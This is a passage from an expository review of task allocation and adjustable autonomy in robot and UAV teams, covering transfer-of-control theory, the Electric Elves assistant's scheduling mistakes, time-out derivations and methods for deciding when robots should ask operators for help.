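At moderate limits, the three new rules completed tasks much faster than the plain version, though none was best in every case. The myopic rule with a cap of two tasks did well over a wide range, but it generated a lot of traffic because robots with short lists kept passing tokens on.

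The right cap also changes during a mission. Okamoto and colleagues had each robot monitor nearby traffic and adjust its own cap to hold the whole team to a target message rate. The robots adapted quickly when the target doubled, but had difficulty when it later fell to a quarter of the new level. That difficulty matters for drones because they may need to cut their radio traffic at short notice.

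Scores can also be wrong. Kalra and Martinoli's *A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation* compared auctions with a much cruder rule, in which each robot headed for the nearest event within a fixed distance and sent no messages. With accurate positions, the auctions handled more events. Once the typical position error exceeded about 8% of the width of the area, both methods handled the same number. When scores are unreliable, comparing candidates carefully is a poor use of bandwidth, which favours a rough threshold over an exact ranking.

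A robot may have no score for a kind of task it has never tried. *Acting on the Unseen* (2026) estimates the robot's ability from the results of teammates that have tried the task, using a method similar to film recommendation. The estimate is exact only if some combination of those teammates' abilities can reproduce the robot's own.

### Aircraft out of radio range

Much current research uses auctions that need no auctioneer. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), each robot builds an ordered list of the tasks it wants, and the robots exchange bids until they agree on who won each task. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies this exchange as a possible bottleneck in large teams, the same problem that tokens were meant to avoid. One remedy is to split the swarm into clusters by location and allocate tasks within each cluster.

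Some recent systems have gone back to central planning for small teams. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent at a ground station turns one sentence from an operator into routes for one to five UAVs. Flight time in simulation followed 332 + 174/*N* seconds for *N* aircraft, so even an unlimited number would finish only about 1.5 times as fast as one. A sixth aircraft would save little time, so there is no pressing need to decentralize.

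Radio loss causes more trouble for methods that negotiate. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six methods, mostly with a team of four robots. When the robots had to agree on an allocation before moving, two methods remained stable in every condition. In one, each robot predicts its teammates' plans, and in the other, each solves the same assignment problem for itself. Three others, including a version of CBBA, became unreliable as messages were lost. Predicting the plans of three teammates is manageable, but predicting those of several hundred would require the detailed team models that LA-DCOP was designed to avoid.

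In *CC-OPI*, Liu and Zhang (2026) simulated rescue drones with a radio range of 250 metres. In a team of ten, each drone had on average fewer than 0.2 others in range. CBBA completed 82% of the reachable tasks on time with full communication, but only 59% when the drones had to agree on all assignments over these short links before setting off. CC-OPI completed 79%. Its drones replan as they fly, favour tasks near their starting positions, and never hand over a task that one of them has begun or nearly reached.

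The method still completed 84.5% of tasks with 128 drones and 384 tasks, but broadcasts per completed task rose from about 55 with ten drones to 99. This increase is not directly comparable with the flat figure for tokens, because Liu and Zhang increased the number of tasks along with the team and a broadcast can reach several drones or none. They also assumed unlimited batteries and no crashes.

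Tokens would work poorly under these conditions because a drone that could not perform a role would usually have no other drone in range to pass it to, and the role would wait. CC-OPI avoids this by giving every drone the full list of initial tasks before launch, so an isolated drone can start on a nearby task, at the risk that another is heading for it too. A token prevents such duplication because only one copy exists, but if its holder crashes, the role is lost unless another aircraft has kept a record. The design in *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) gives each group of drones its own copy of the task list and has every cut-off group elect a leader. A task can then stay on the list after its assigned aircraft is lost, though the copies may differ until the groups are back in contact.

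## When to ask, how long to wait and when to act alone

An aircraft that cannot take a role passes the token on at once. But an operator who is busy or away from the screen may not reply, so the program that sent the request needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Scerri and colleagues developed their 2002 theory of transfer-of-control strategies to address this problem, after simpler rules had failed in their own office.

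### Failures in the Electric Elves

Friday, the assistant program in the Electric Elves system, first learned its behaviour from examples. Each time a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One tree selected an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it or leave the decision to the user.

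When Friday left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues would turn up for a meeting and sit there with no word on whether the missing person was coming. The group then added a time-out, so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without a reply. This helped, but once the system was running day and night it made some dramatic mistakes:

- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, because the time-out forced it to pick an action and it picked the wrong one.
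- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division after generalizing too far from its training examples.
- Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time-out.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

Changing the length of the time-out would not have prevented all of these failures. A longer one might have saved the research meeting, but it would have kept people waiting on other days and would not have stopped the repeated delays to the other meeting. Friday did not account for how bad a wrong cancellation would be. It could have postponed the research meeting to give Pynadath longer to answer, and replaced fifty short delays with one long one, but it did not plan ahead. Scerri and colleagues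 thought C4.5 might eventually have learned all this, but only from a very large amount of data.

### Four inputs and a notation

The theory scores each possible course of action using four inputs:

- Decision quality is the average value of the decision that a particular person or program would make at a given time. It reflects both how often the decision would be right and how much harm the mistakes would do.
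- Response probability describes how likely that person or program is to have replied by a given time.
- Wait cost is the loss to the team from leaving the decision unmade up to a given time. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline, after which waiting does no further harm.
- A delaying action rearranges the team's plans so that a late decision does less damage. It has a price, and it buys a certain amount of time.

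In the valley search, Aircraft 41 has to decide whether to give up the ravine, and its wait cost includes the time the ground party stands idle. A delaying action might be a message telling the party to check a nearby track first, which disrupts their plan a little but makes the decision about the ravine less urgent.

A transfer-of-control strategy is written as a sequence of letters. H means the human has the decision, A means the agent has it, D is a delaying action, and a number in brackets is a time limit. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself. Under HDHA, it asks, takes a delaying action, waits again and finally acts alone. Friday's original behaviour was plain H, and the time-out changed it to H(5)A.

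Each sequence starts by giving one decision-maker control, and every later step can be a transfer of control or a delay. With three possible decision-makers, there are 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 six-step sequences, before counting the agent's choices of time limits.

To score a sequence, the agent takes each moment at which a reply might come, subtracts the wait cost at that moment from the quality of the decision, and averages the results according to how likely each moment is. For H(*T*)A, with a time-out of *T*, the expected utility is:

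EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ p(*t*) [Q_H − W(*t*)] d*t* + S(*T*) [Q_A(*T*) − W(*T*)]

Here p(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and S(*T*) is the chance that no reply has come by *T*. Q_H and Q_A are the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the wait cost. The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers cases where the agent has to act.

### Deriving the time-out

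Scerri and colleagues point out that the best moment to transfer control comes from differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero. The simplest case has a human who is equally likely to reply in any given second, however long the request has been waiting. If the response rate is ρ per second, the average response time is 1/ρ, the density p(*t*) is ρe^(−ρ*t*), and the chance of silence up to *T* is e^(−ρ*T*). Treating the human's decision quality as constant, the derivative is:

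EU′(*T*) = e^(−ρ*T*) [ρ(Q_H − Q_A(*T*)) + Q_A′(*T*) − W′(*T*)]

The factor in front is always positive, so waiting a little longer pays as long as:

ρ(Q_H − Q_A(*T*)) + Q_A′(*T*) > W′(*T*)

The left side is the gain from waiting another second. The human may reply, with probability ρ, which improves the decision by Q_H − Q_A, and the agent's own decision may also improve as it gathers information. The right side is the loss to the team from that second of delay. Earlier losses do not appear because the agent cannot recover them by acting now.

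Suppose an operator's decision about the ravine is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 6, and neither value changes with time. The operators reply after 60 seconds on average, so ρ is 1/60. The expected gain from each further second of waiting is then (10 − 6)/60, or about 0.067 points.

If the wait cost rises at a steady rate, both sides of the inequality are constant. The agent should ask and wait indefinitely if the rate is below 0.067 points per second, and act at once if it is above. At 0.05, for example, waiting for the operator is worth 10 − 60 × 0.05 = 7 points, more than the 6 points for acting alone, but at 0.08 it is worth only 5.2. A finite time-out is never the best choice, because the situation after a minute of silence is the same as it was at the start.

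Time-outs become useful when each second of delay does more harm than the one before. Suppose the penalty for waiting *t* seconds is 0.001*t*², which grows slowly at first and then faster as the ground party loses daylight. Its rate of increase is 0.002*t*, which reaches 0.067 after about 33 seconds.

| Time-out | Chance of a reply in time | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (act at once) | 0% | 6.0 |
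| 15 seconds | 22% | 6.7 |
| 33 seconds | 43% | 6.9 |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 6.6 |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 4.0 |
| None (wait for a reply) | 100% | 2.8 |

With the best time-out, the operator usually doesn't answer before the request expires. Any time-out between 15 and 60 seconds loses at most 0.3 points compared with the best one, so the exact value within that range matters little. But if the time-out is longer than about 87 seconds, the agent would do better not to ask at all. A three-minute time-out is therefore worse than not asking, even though it nearly guarantees an answer.

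An agent can wait longer if its own decision improves in the meantime. For example, if Aircraft 41 keeps filming while it waits and its decision improves by 0.02 quality points per second, the best time-out rises to about 37 seconds.

The point where the two sides are equal is not always the best time to stop waiting, because the wait cost stops rising after the deadline. An agent that has waited that long loses nothing by waiting further, so a designer has to compare the best time-out before the deadline with never timing out.

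The first of the article's three lemmas concerns whether an agent should take control back at all. If at some moment the expected further loss from leaving the decision with the human exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over the agent's, a strategy that ends with the agent taking control beats the same strategy without that final step. In the example where losses grow faster over time, the expected loss measured from the start is 7.2 points, against an advantage of 4, so the agent should eventually take over. With a steady loss of 0.05 points per second, the expected loss is only 3 points, so the agent should not take over.

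### Buying time

A delaying action sets the wait-cost clock back. Suppose the agent makes the delay at time Δ, and the delay buys an amount of time *D*. The total cost of a decision at a later time *t* is then:

W(Δ) + W(*t* − *D*) − W(Δ − *D*) + price of the delay

The first term is the team's loss by the time of the delay. The next two terms give the further loss, calculated as if everything happened *D* earlier. The article's table of equations matches this, but the formula in its running text has two signs reversed.

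In the example where the penalty for waiting steepens, suppose Aircraft 41 has heard nothing after 30 seconds and messages the ground party to check the track, which gains 30 seconds. A decision at 60 seconds now loses 0.9 points for each half-minute, plus a penalty for the message, instead of 3.6 points. The best time-out moves from 33 seconds to 63. Before subtracting the message penalty, the strategy is worth about 7.5 points instead of 6.9. The aircraft sends the message only if the operator has not replied within 30 seconds, which happens 61% of the time, so the message is worth sending if its penalty is below about 0.9 points.

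Under the second lemma, a strategy should include a delay exactly when the expected saving in wait costs exceeds the cost of the delay. Scerri and colleagues plotted this saving for wait costs that rise exponentially and found that it was largest at intermediate human response rates. An operator who is unlikely to reply will probably not use the extra time, and one who replies within seconds does not need it.

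The third lemma is that any number of delays can be best, depending on quality, response probability and wait cost. The ravine example shows how the number can grow. Each 30-second delay resets the clock, and the operator is as likely to reply in the next second as before, so Aircraft 41 faces the same choice half a minute later. If each delay carries the same fixed penalty and the first is worthwhile, every later one will be too, which would recreate Friday's fifty delays.

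Each delay carries a larger penalty than the last because other people lose patience. If the penalty is 0.5 points for the first delay and 1.0 for the second, a second delay is not worthwhile at a time when a first delay would have been.

Together, the lemmas show that no single strategy is best in every situation. The agent should ask and wait when delay does little harm, and act alone when delay does serious harm and its own decision is nearly as good as the human's. Longer sequences help between these two cases, though sometimes only in a narrow range of conditions, and a complicated strategy can score worse than a simple one.

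In the office, those conditions could change quickly. Users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their workstation, but an hour to answer on a handheld device and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. A strategy that suited a user at a desk could therefore stop suiting the same user once they left the building.

Scerri and colleagues calculated scores for several such cases. For a small meeting with an active participant who was in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking and then acting scored 41.9, and adding a delay between the two raised the score slightly to 42.05. For a large meeting with a passive participant away from the department, acting alone and asking first both scored 14.6, and adding a delay cut the score to 7.7.

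Waiting forever scored −277 in the first case and about −2 × 10¹⁷ in the second. The second loss is so large because Scerri and colleagues assumed exponential wait costs, partly to simplify the mathematics, so it should not be read as an estimate of lost working hours. When such costs grow faster than the chance of still having no reply shrinks, the expected loss keeps growing until the deadline.

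The theory also explains the mixed results of the five-minute time-out, H(5)A. The strategy does well when Friday's decision is about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's decision is ten times better, because Friday still takes over when the time runs out.

### The Markov decision process version

Choosing one strategy in advance does not work well when the user keeps moving. Scerri and colleagues therefore turned the theory into a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a problem as a series of steps. At each step, the agent chooses an action, receives a reward or penalty, and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action.

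In the basic version, the state records who has control, whether they have replied and what time it is. The agent can transfer control, wait or impose a delay, which moves the clock back but carries a penalty. When a human has control, the chance of moving to an answered state is the chance that they reply during that step. If they don't reply, the clock advances and the team incurs a penalty for waiting through that interval. A reply ends the process, and the reward is the quality of that person's decision.

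Value iteration, a standard method, then finds the best action in every state. It repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that could follow, until the values stop changing much. The result is a policy, in effect a table with one action for each state. A strategy such as HDHA is one sequence of actions from that table, and the sequence can change if the user leaves the office partway through.

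Friday's MDP for meetings had 2,800 states, largely because it divided time very finely. Friday could not observe when a user would arrive, so it used the user's location as a guide. Somebody still away from the department shortly before a meeting was unlikely to be on time. The designers gave a fourth delay of the same meeting an infinite penalty, which ruled out a repeat of the fifty delays. In one policy, Friday asked the user, waited, and then in some situations announced a 15-minute delay on its own.

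Users could also impose their own constraints. Some forbade Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime, and others forbade it to act alone in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at the time of the meeting. If every action in some state is forbidden, Friday must also avoid any action that might lead to that state. When constraints conflict, Friday puts obeying prohibitions before meeting requirements, and both before expected utility.

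Merging all the users' constraints gave a set of ten, which removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the test version and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28%. The constraints still left the MDP with a very large number of possible strategies. For a drone team, a similar constraint could stop an aircraft from marking a ravine as searched without a person's agreement.

### Results in the office and in simulation

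Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday made at least half of these changes without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that after the MDP replaced the decision trees, Friday never repeated its serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

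This is good evidence that the method was usable, but weaker evidence that its success was due to the theory. The users belonged to the research group that built the system, and no comparison group used a simpler fix, such as the old time-out with a ban on cancelling meetings and a limit on delays. People also adapted to the software, with some arriving a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), the team's later account of the project, includes social norms and privacy among its main lessons.

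Friday's strategies agreed closely with the theory. When a user's location did not change, the MDP often began with one or more delays to reduce its uncertainty. Apart from these delays, it followed the strategy that the mathematical model scored highest. However, the MDP and the model share their main assumptions about quality, cost and response, so their agreement shows that the MDP represented the model faithfully but does not show that the assumptions were right.

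The auctions that chose speakers for research meetings provided a more useful check. Conditions varied little between auctions, so the theory predicted that a single strategy would suit them all. Scerri and colleagues replaced the MDP code with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then acted. They replayed three auctions from the log files. The MDP had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the shorter code would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23%.

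To test whether complicated strategies were useful outside the office, the group generated random cases with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of them, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the penalty for waiting rose very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When the penalty rose fast, it was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance and then take over. At rates in between, the best strategies varied much more in length but usually had fewer than eight steps. Every case included an agent that could answer instantly but made the worst decisions, which helps explain why asking first and taking over later did so well.

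Scerri and colleagues also varied the MDP's penalties one at a time and counted the states in which the policy was to ask the user. As the penalty for a delay increased, the count rose and then fell, so Friday acted least autonomously when that penalty was moderate.

Aircraft 41 would behave in much the same way. The agent can redirect the ground party without asking if doing so would cause almost no harm, and can safely rule it out without asking if it would ruin the search. The operator's judgement is most useful when the harm would be moderate and both options look reasonable.

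Varying the penalty for keeping the other attendees waiting gave a similar curve for a different reason. When the penalty was low, Friday's mistakes did little harm. When it was high, Friday acted alone despite making poor decisions, because waiting for a slow reply would have done too much harm. Designers therefore cannot assume that a team that makes few requests faces easy decisions.

These counts weight all states equally, including those that almost never occur. A policy with many states marked "ask" could produce few requests in practice, so the curves do not directly measure an operator's workload.

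In the experiments, the number of states in which Friday asked stayed fairly level as the average response time increased, then dropped quickly. The response time at which it dropped depended on the penalty for contacting the user. Changing the value assigned to a meeting held without the user also changed the policies substantially. The settings used in the office fell in ranges where the policies changed little, so small errors did little harm, but the settings for another application might not.

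Scerri and colleagues also applied the model to robots. Goodrich and colleagues had tested four ways of controlling robots remotely and measured how performance fell the longer the operator neglected them. Neglect did less damage when the robots had more autonomy. Scerri and colleagues represented each control method as a strategy and got curves of the same general shape. They made this comparison after the robot results were available, and it was only qualitative, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

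### Where the assumptions fail

The agent needs to know how quickly people reply. Suppose Aircraft 41 uses the 33-second time-out with the same steepening penalty for waiting, but the operators take five minutes on average. The strategy is then worth about 5.4 points, less than the 6 for acting at once. Even the best time-out, just under seven seconds, would add only 0.04 points to that 6. The decision and the operator's knowledge of the ravine are the same as before, but the slower replies have turned asking from a good idea into a nearly useless one.

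The longer a request goes unanswered, the more likely it is that the message got lost or the operator has left. The assumption that a person is equally likely to reply in any given second ignores this. The time-out rule still works if ρ stands for the chance of a reply in the next second given that none has come so far, but ρ then falls as time passes.

Suppose three requests in ten never reach an operator, and replies to the others take 60 seconds on average. If the penalty for each second of waiting grows over time, the best time-out falls from 33 seconds to about 21. The change matters more with a steady penalty of 0.04 points per second, where the original calculation had the agent waiting indefinitely but it should now give up after about 26 seconds. Lost messages alone can therefore justify a time-out, even when the penalty is steady. If an aircraft knows that nobody can receive its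 request, it gains nothing by waiting.

Decision quality is harder to estimate than response time, because a system can record when people reply but may never be able to check whether they were right. Friday's MDP treated a user's answer as correct. That is reasonable when the question is whether the user will attend a meeting, since the user largely controls the answer. It is riskier when an operator has a few seconds to look at a blurred image. If the operator's decision is worth 7 points instead of 10, the best time-out drops from 33 seconds to about 8, and keeping the 33-second time-out reduces the expected utility to about 5.7, again less than acting at once.

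The agent can also misjudge itself. If it mistakes the hikers for deer and gives that identification a high quality score, the formula favours acting alone. The formula cannot correct the error because it only compares the scores it receives. Tambe's agent, Friday, made the same kind of error when it cancelled his meeting with the director. The MDP guarded against that mistake by setting a large penalty for wrong cancellations, but this works only for mistakes the designer anticipated.

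The most serious difficulty for a large team is that the theory considers one decision at a time. As Scerri and colleagues acknowledge, giving a person many decisions makes a prompt answer to any one of them less likely. In the office, each Friday agent had its own user. If a hundred aircraft share two operators, every request slows the replies to the others. Each agent could calculate a sensible time-out from last week's response times, but their combined requests could make those times out of date. If a wave of requests raised the average reply time from one minute to five, a useful strategy would become harmful for every aircraft in the queue.

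Agents also affect one another's choices before any person replies. In an example from Scerri and colleagues, if one Friday agent is likely to delay a meeting, another might avoid bothering its own user. Similarly, if Aircraft 42 is about to send the ground party elsewhere, Aircraft 41 has less reason to take over its own decision quickly. To account for this, each agent would need to model the others' strategies, a problem Scerri and colleagues left for later work. When they applied the strategies to UAV teams, agents also had to recognize which of the team's many decisions deserved a person's attention.

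## How a team picks decisions to send to people

A team of a hundred aircraft constantly makes coordination decisions. Most are too small to send to an operator, and no program keeps a list of them all. The team must identify a decision as one for an operator before an agent can work out how long to wait for an answer.

In their 2004 work on UAV teams, Scerri and colleagues chose which decisions to send to people by examining roles. In many coordination programs, the work of filling a role is implicit in a fixed exchange of messages, so another program can't inspect it. Their design treats each piece of coordination, such as finding an aircraft for a second look, as a separate task. A program can then check the task's progress and judge whether a person could help, which they call meta-reasoning.

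### Three signs of trouble

Three conditions trigger a report: a role that nobody can fill, an aircraft that has been idle too long, and a plan that has run past its expected time. For each condition, the table gives an example from the valley search, some choices an operator might have, and a cautious default action.

| Trigger | In the valley | What an operator could choose | Cautious default |
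|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled role | No aircraft will relay video from the warm patch | Drop the plan, wait, or pull an aircraft off other work | Hold the role back and try again later |
| Idle aircraft | Aircraft 63 has finished its sector and has no new role | Give it a new area, move it closer to likely work, or bring it home | Leave it available |
| Overdue plan | Aircraft 41 is still searching its ravine after thirty minutes | Continue, cancel, or send a second aircraft | Let the plan continue |

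None of these triggers identifies a cause. The relay role may be unfilled because its threshold is too high, the only suitable aircraft has crashed, or every aircraft is busy. Aircraft 63 may be idle because the team has more aircraft than work.

All three tests use only local knowledge. A proxy can measure how long a role has gone unfilled, how long its own aircraft has been idle, or how far a plan has overrun. It would need the status of every open role in the team to establish that Aircraft 63 is really being wasted, and collecting that would bring back the traffic that tokens were designed to avoid.

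Local tests raise false alarms. For example, a proxy may report that the relay role is unfilled when a distant aircraft is seconds away from accepting it. The design still favors reporting too much over too little, because nobody can solve a real problem that a proxy fails to report, while a false report wastes only a few messages if a program examines it before any person does. Over-reporting would be a mistake if every report went straight to an operator's screen.

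The team also keeps working while a request is pending, because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air for two minutes and the situation keeps changing in the meantime. This avoids what happened to Tambe's helicopter company, which waited indefinitely for a scout that had crashed.

### One request from start to finish

For example, if the relay role has gone unfilled for five minutes, a proxy creates a mobile agent, a small program that carries the open decision. The agent may visit an operator's proxy to read estimates of how busy each person is before choosing a transfer-of-control strategy.

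If one operator has six questions waiting and the other has one, the agent might ask the second operator, wait 30 seconds for an answer, and decide by itself if none comes. If both have six, it may decide at once without asking either.

The scheme suits a large team because no central dispatcher has to handle every request. But because the agents do not plan together, two of them could see at the same moment that an operator has a light workload and both send that operator their questions. The operator would then respond more slowly than either agent had estimated.

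### Eighty munitions and two simulated commanders

Scerri and colleagues tested the design on a simulated team of 80 wide area search munitions. The two commanders were also simulated and took between 5 seconds and 2 minutes to answer. The researchers ran six scenarios ten times each, with about 100 requests per run. Only about 20% of requests reached a commander, and the mobile agents settled the rest.

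The commanders' slow answers largely explain the low share. If their answering times were spread evenly between the two limits, an average answer took about a minute, and a hundred answers would have occupied each commander for about 52 minutes. Once a few requests have reached the commanders, later agents find them busy, expect slow replies, and either keep their decisions or take them back early. The lenient triggers add to the load by producing requests that hardly need a person.

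As a result, agents may make urgent decisions themselves while a person handles minor ones, which is a serious fault. For example, a commander may have just started to consider where to send an idle munition when a plan to attack a moving target loses one of its members. The decision about the plan can't wait, so its agent makes it alone while the commander finishes the first one. Each agent weighs its own decision against the expected delay, and nothing compares the two decisions. Urgent decisions are less likely to reach a person because they can't wait as long for a busy commander.

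No real people took part in the simulation, so it cannot show whether a person would understand such requests or answer them within two minutes. The requests concerned coordination, not permission to strike. The study measured how decisions moved around the team, not whether the commanders' answers improved the team's results. The twenty or so decisions that reached a commander in each run may have made little difference to those results.

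Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, noted that human advice had at times made teams perform worse in earlier disaster simulations. A person may have a better overall view of a fire-fighting operation but lack accurate, timely information about each engine. The RIAACT system therefore let agents challenge a human decision that looked harmful if there was time to resolve the disagreement before the deadline.

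In a test with six simulated fire engines and a simulated human, this approach saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, because the fires were due to spread in 8.7 seconds. The test assumed that half of the agents' objections were useful, a figure a real team would have to measure.

### Detecting stalled progress

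The overdue-plan trigger depends on someone's estimate of how long a plan should take. A robot can instead monitor its own progress. In *Asking for Help through Adaptable Autonomy in Robotic Search and Rescue* (Kane, Velagapudi and Scerri, 2011), each robot detected when its task had stopped advancing. It then considered several options, including sending a request to a "Call Center" that alerted the operators. As in the munition team, a robot could detect a problem without interrupting a person.

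People differ over when a robot needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recorded runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let them step in once per run. Novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced operators, who gave the robot longer to recover by itself. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

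The simplest monitors use fixed limits. Under one rule, a robot requests help if it moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the explored area has not grown for 10 seconds. A robot correctly backing out of a dead end would trigger a request under the second limit.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with a program that learned when to ask from 134 recorded episodes of semi-autonomous navigation. During training, the program also predicted how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's intervention would help. Its requests were concentrated in cases where it predicted little progress alone. Among those cases, it asked more often when it predicted that intervention would help a lot.

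Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors, in three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking objects that the robot had detected.

| Average per session | No requests | Fixed limits | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of requests | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
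| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned program explored about 14% more ground than the fixed limits with 37% fewer requests, but participants did not trust it significantly more or find its requests more useful. This study is better evidence than the munition simulation because real people answered the requests and the team's results improved. However, most participants were novices, and each supervised only one robot.

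The training method could cause trouble in a larger team. If the robot asked for help and nobody came, it still earned a point as long as it remained stuck, because the request had been justified. That is sensible for one robot, but in a team of a hundred it would teach each aircraft to keep asking when the operators were already overloaded. The study leaves the problem of robots competing for an operator's attention to future work.

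Another way to detect failure is to compare the robot's behaviour with successful examples. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for robot arms in which a detector measures how far the current attempt has drifted from the closest human demonstration. The detector sets its alarm threshold from earlier successful runs. When the drift exceeds the threshold, the robot's help request joins a queue, and the earliest request goes to an idle operator.

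The detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy over four tasks, where accuracy is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag. But in a separate comparison on one task, hanging a mug on a holder, it caught 78% of failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of successful runs. In one false alarm, the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but eventually hung it up. The detector was also slow to detect some early failures.

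False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a hundred aircraft each carry out one task, five of them fail, and a detector has the error rates from the mug task. It would flag about four of the five failures, but it would also mistake about 17 of the 95 successes for failures, so roughly four in five requests would be unnecessary.

A single detector may also miss whole classes of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with two parts. One detects erratic behaviour by measuring how much the robot's planned actions change from moment to moment. The other uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to judge whether steady-looking behaviour is getting the task done. The second part is needed to catch failures such as an aircraft flying smooth circles over a ravine it has already searched. Sentinel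 detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them, so a help request based on it may come too late to prevent harm.

### Measuring uncertainty

An aircraft can make good progress toward the wrong goal. If Aircraft 41 mistakes a hiker for a deer and flies on, its search stays on schedule, so no progress monitor raises an alarm. A measure of uncertainty might catch the mistake before the aircraft leaves.

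Suppose its software gives a warm patch a 55% chance of being a person, 35% of being a deer and 10% of being a sun-warmed rock. These percentages are hard to use directly because models are often overconfident. A method called conformal prediction corrects for this using past cases in which the right answer is known:

1. For each past case, calculate a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
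2. Choose how often the right answer must be among the options kept, say 85% of the time. With 80 past cases, the cut-off is then the 69th-lowest score.
3. In a new case, keep every option whose probability is at least one minus the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, Aircraft 41 keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%, which leaves "person" and "deer". *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied this method to robots that plan with language models, and a robot asked for help whenever more than one option remained. If Aircraft 41's model had given "person" 80% and the others 10% each, only "person" would have remained and the aircraft could have acted alone.

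The 85% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones. If the method was calibrated over open moorland, the guarantee might not hold in a wooded ravine. The guarantee also does not limit how many requests the robot makes. If a model's probabilities are poor, the method maintains 85% coverage by keeping many options, and the robot asks for help with nearly every decision.

The 2023 method also assumed that the robot could carry out whichever option it chose. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, added "none of the above" to the list of options. If one workable action remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks a question in words, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and demonstrate a correction. An operator can answer a question much faster than they can steer a robot, so the distinction could save a lot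 of time in a large team.

In a task where the robot placed a cup in one of two bins, people intervened in about 6% of the robot's steps under this scheme. The rate was 10% when a person watched and chose when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control program disagreed. Part of the reduction depends on the counting method, because Yuan and colleagues counted each answer to a question as one step, however long the person took to think about it.

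A drone does not always need to ask a person when it is uncertain. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a drone that finds a clue can ignore it, change its own plan, ask the swarm for help or refer the decision to a person. The software keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, such as following trails or searching near water. A drone needs approval to depart from a strategy that is clearly the most probable, but when several are about equally probable, it can switch among them and only notify the operator.

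This reverses the usual rule that a machine should ask when it is uncertain. The reason is that when several strategies look equally good, the expected loss from choosing the wrong one is small, but a drone that abandons a strategy that looked clearly best because of one clue may be acting on a language model's mistake.

For example, suppose searching the area around the last known position has a probability of 65% and searching near water has 12%. A drone then finds a red hat like the missing child's in a lake, and the software gives the clue a strength of 0.8. The new probability for the water search is:

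(1.8 × 0.12) / (1 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 0.20

The area search falls only to 59%, so the drone must ask before switching. The water search would need three clues of that strength to move ahead. A separate rule weighs a detour's likely value against the resources it would use. A drone can make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree without asking, but a detour that would use too much for its likely value goes into a queue for a person or the swarm's planner.

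Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate the design with a simulated search by seven drones, in which a person approved the switch to the water and a drone then found the child on the shore. They set many of the probabilities by hand and had not yet compared the system with an ordinary grid search. The system also took two and a half to nearly four minutes to decide whether to ask the operator a question, because it first ran five stages of language-model reasoning that each took 30 to 45 seconds. By comparison, Aircraft 41's best time-out was 33 seconds in the earlier ravine example, where waiting did more harm with each passing second.

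## How many requests an operator can answer

The time-outs in the ravine example are based on an average operator reply time of 60 seconds. In a real team, that average depends on how many drones share an operator, how often each needs help and how long each answer takes.

### The fan-out formula

Interaction time is the time an operator spends on one robot each time it needs attention. Neglect time is the time a robot works acceptably without attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, picture a robot's effectiveness declining from the moment the operator turns away. Its neglect time ends when its effectiveness drops below a chosen minimum. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working effectively, is then:

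fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

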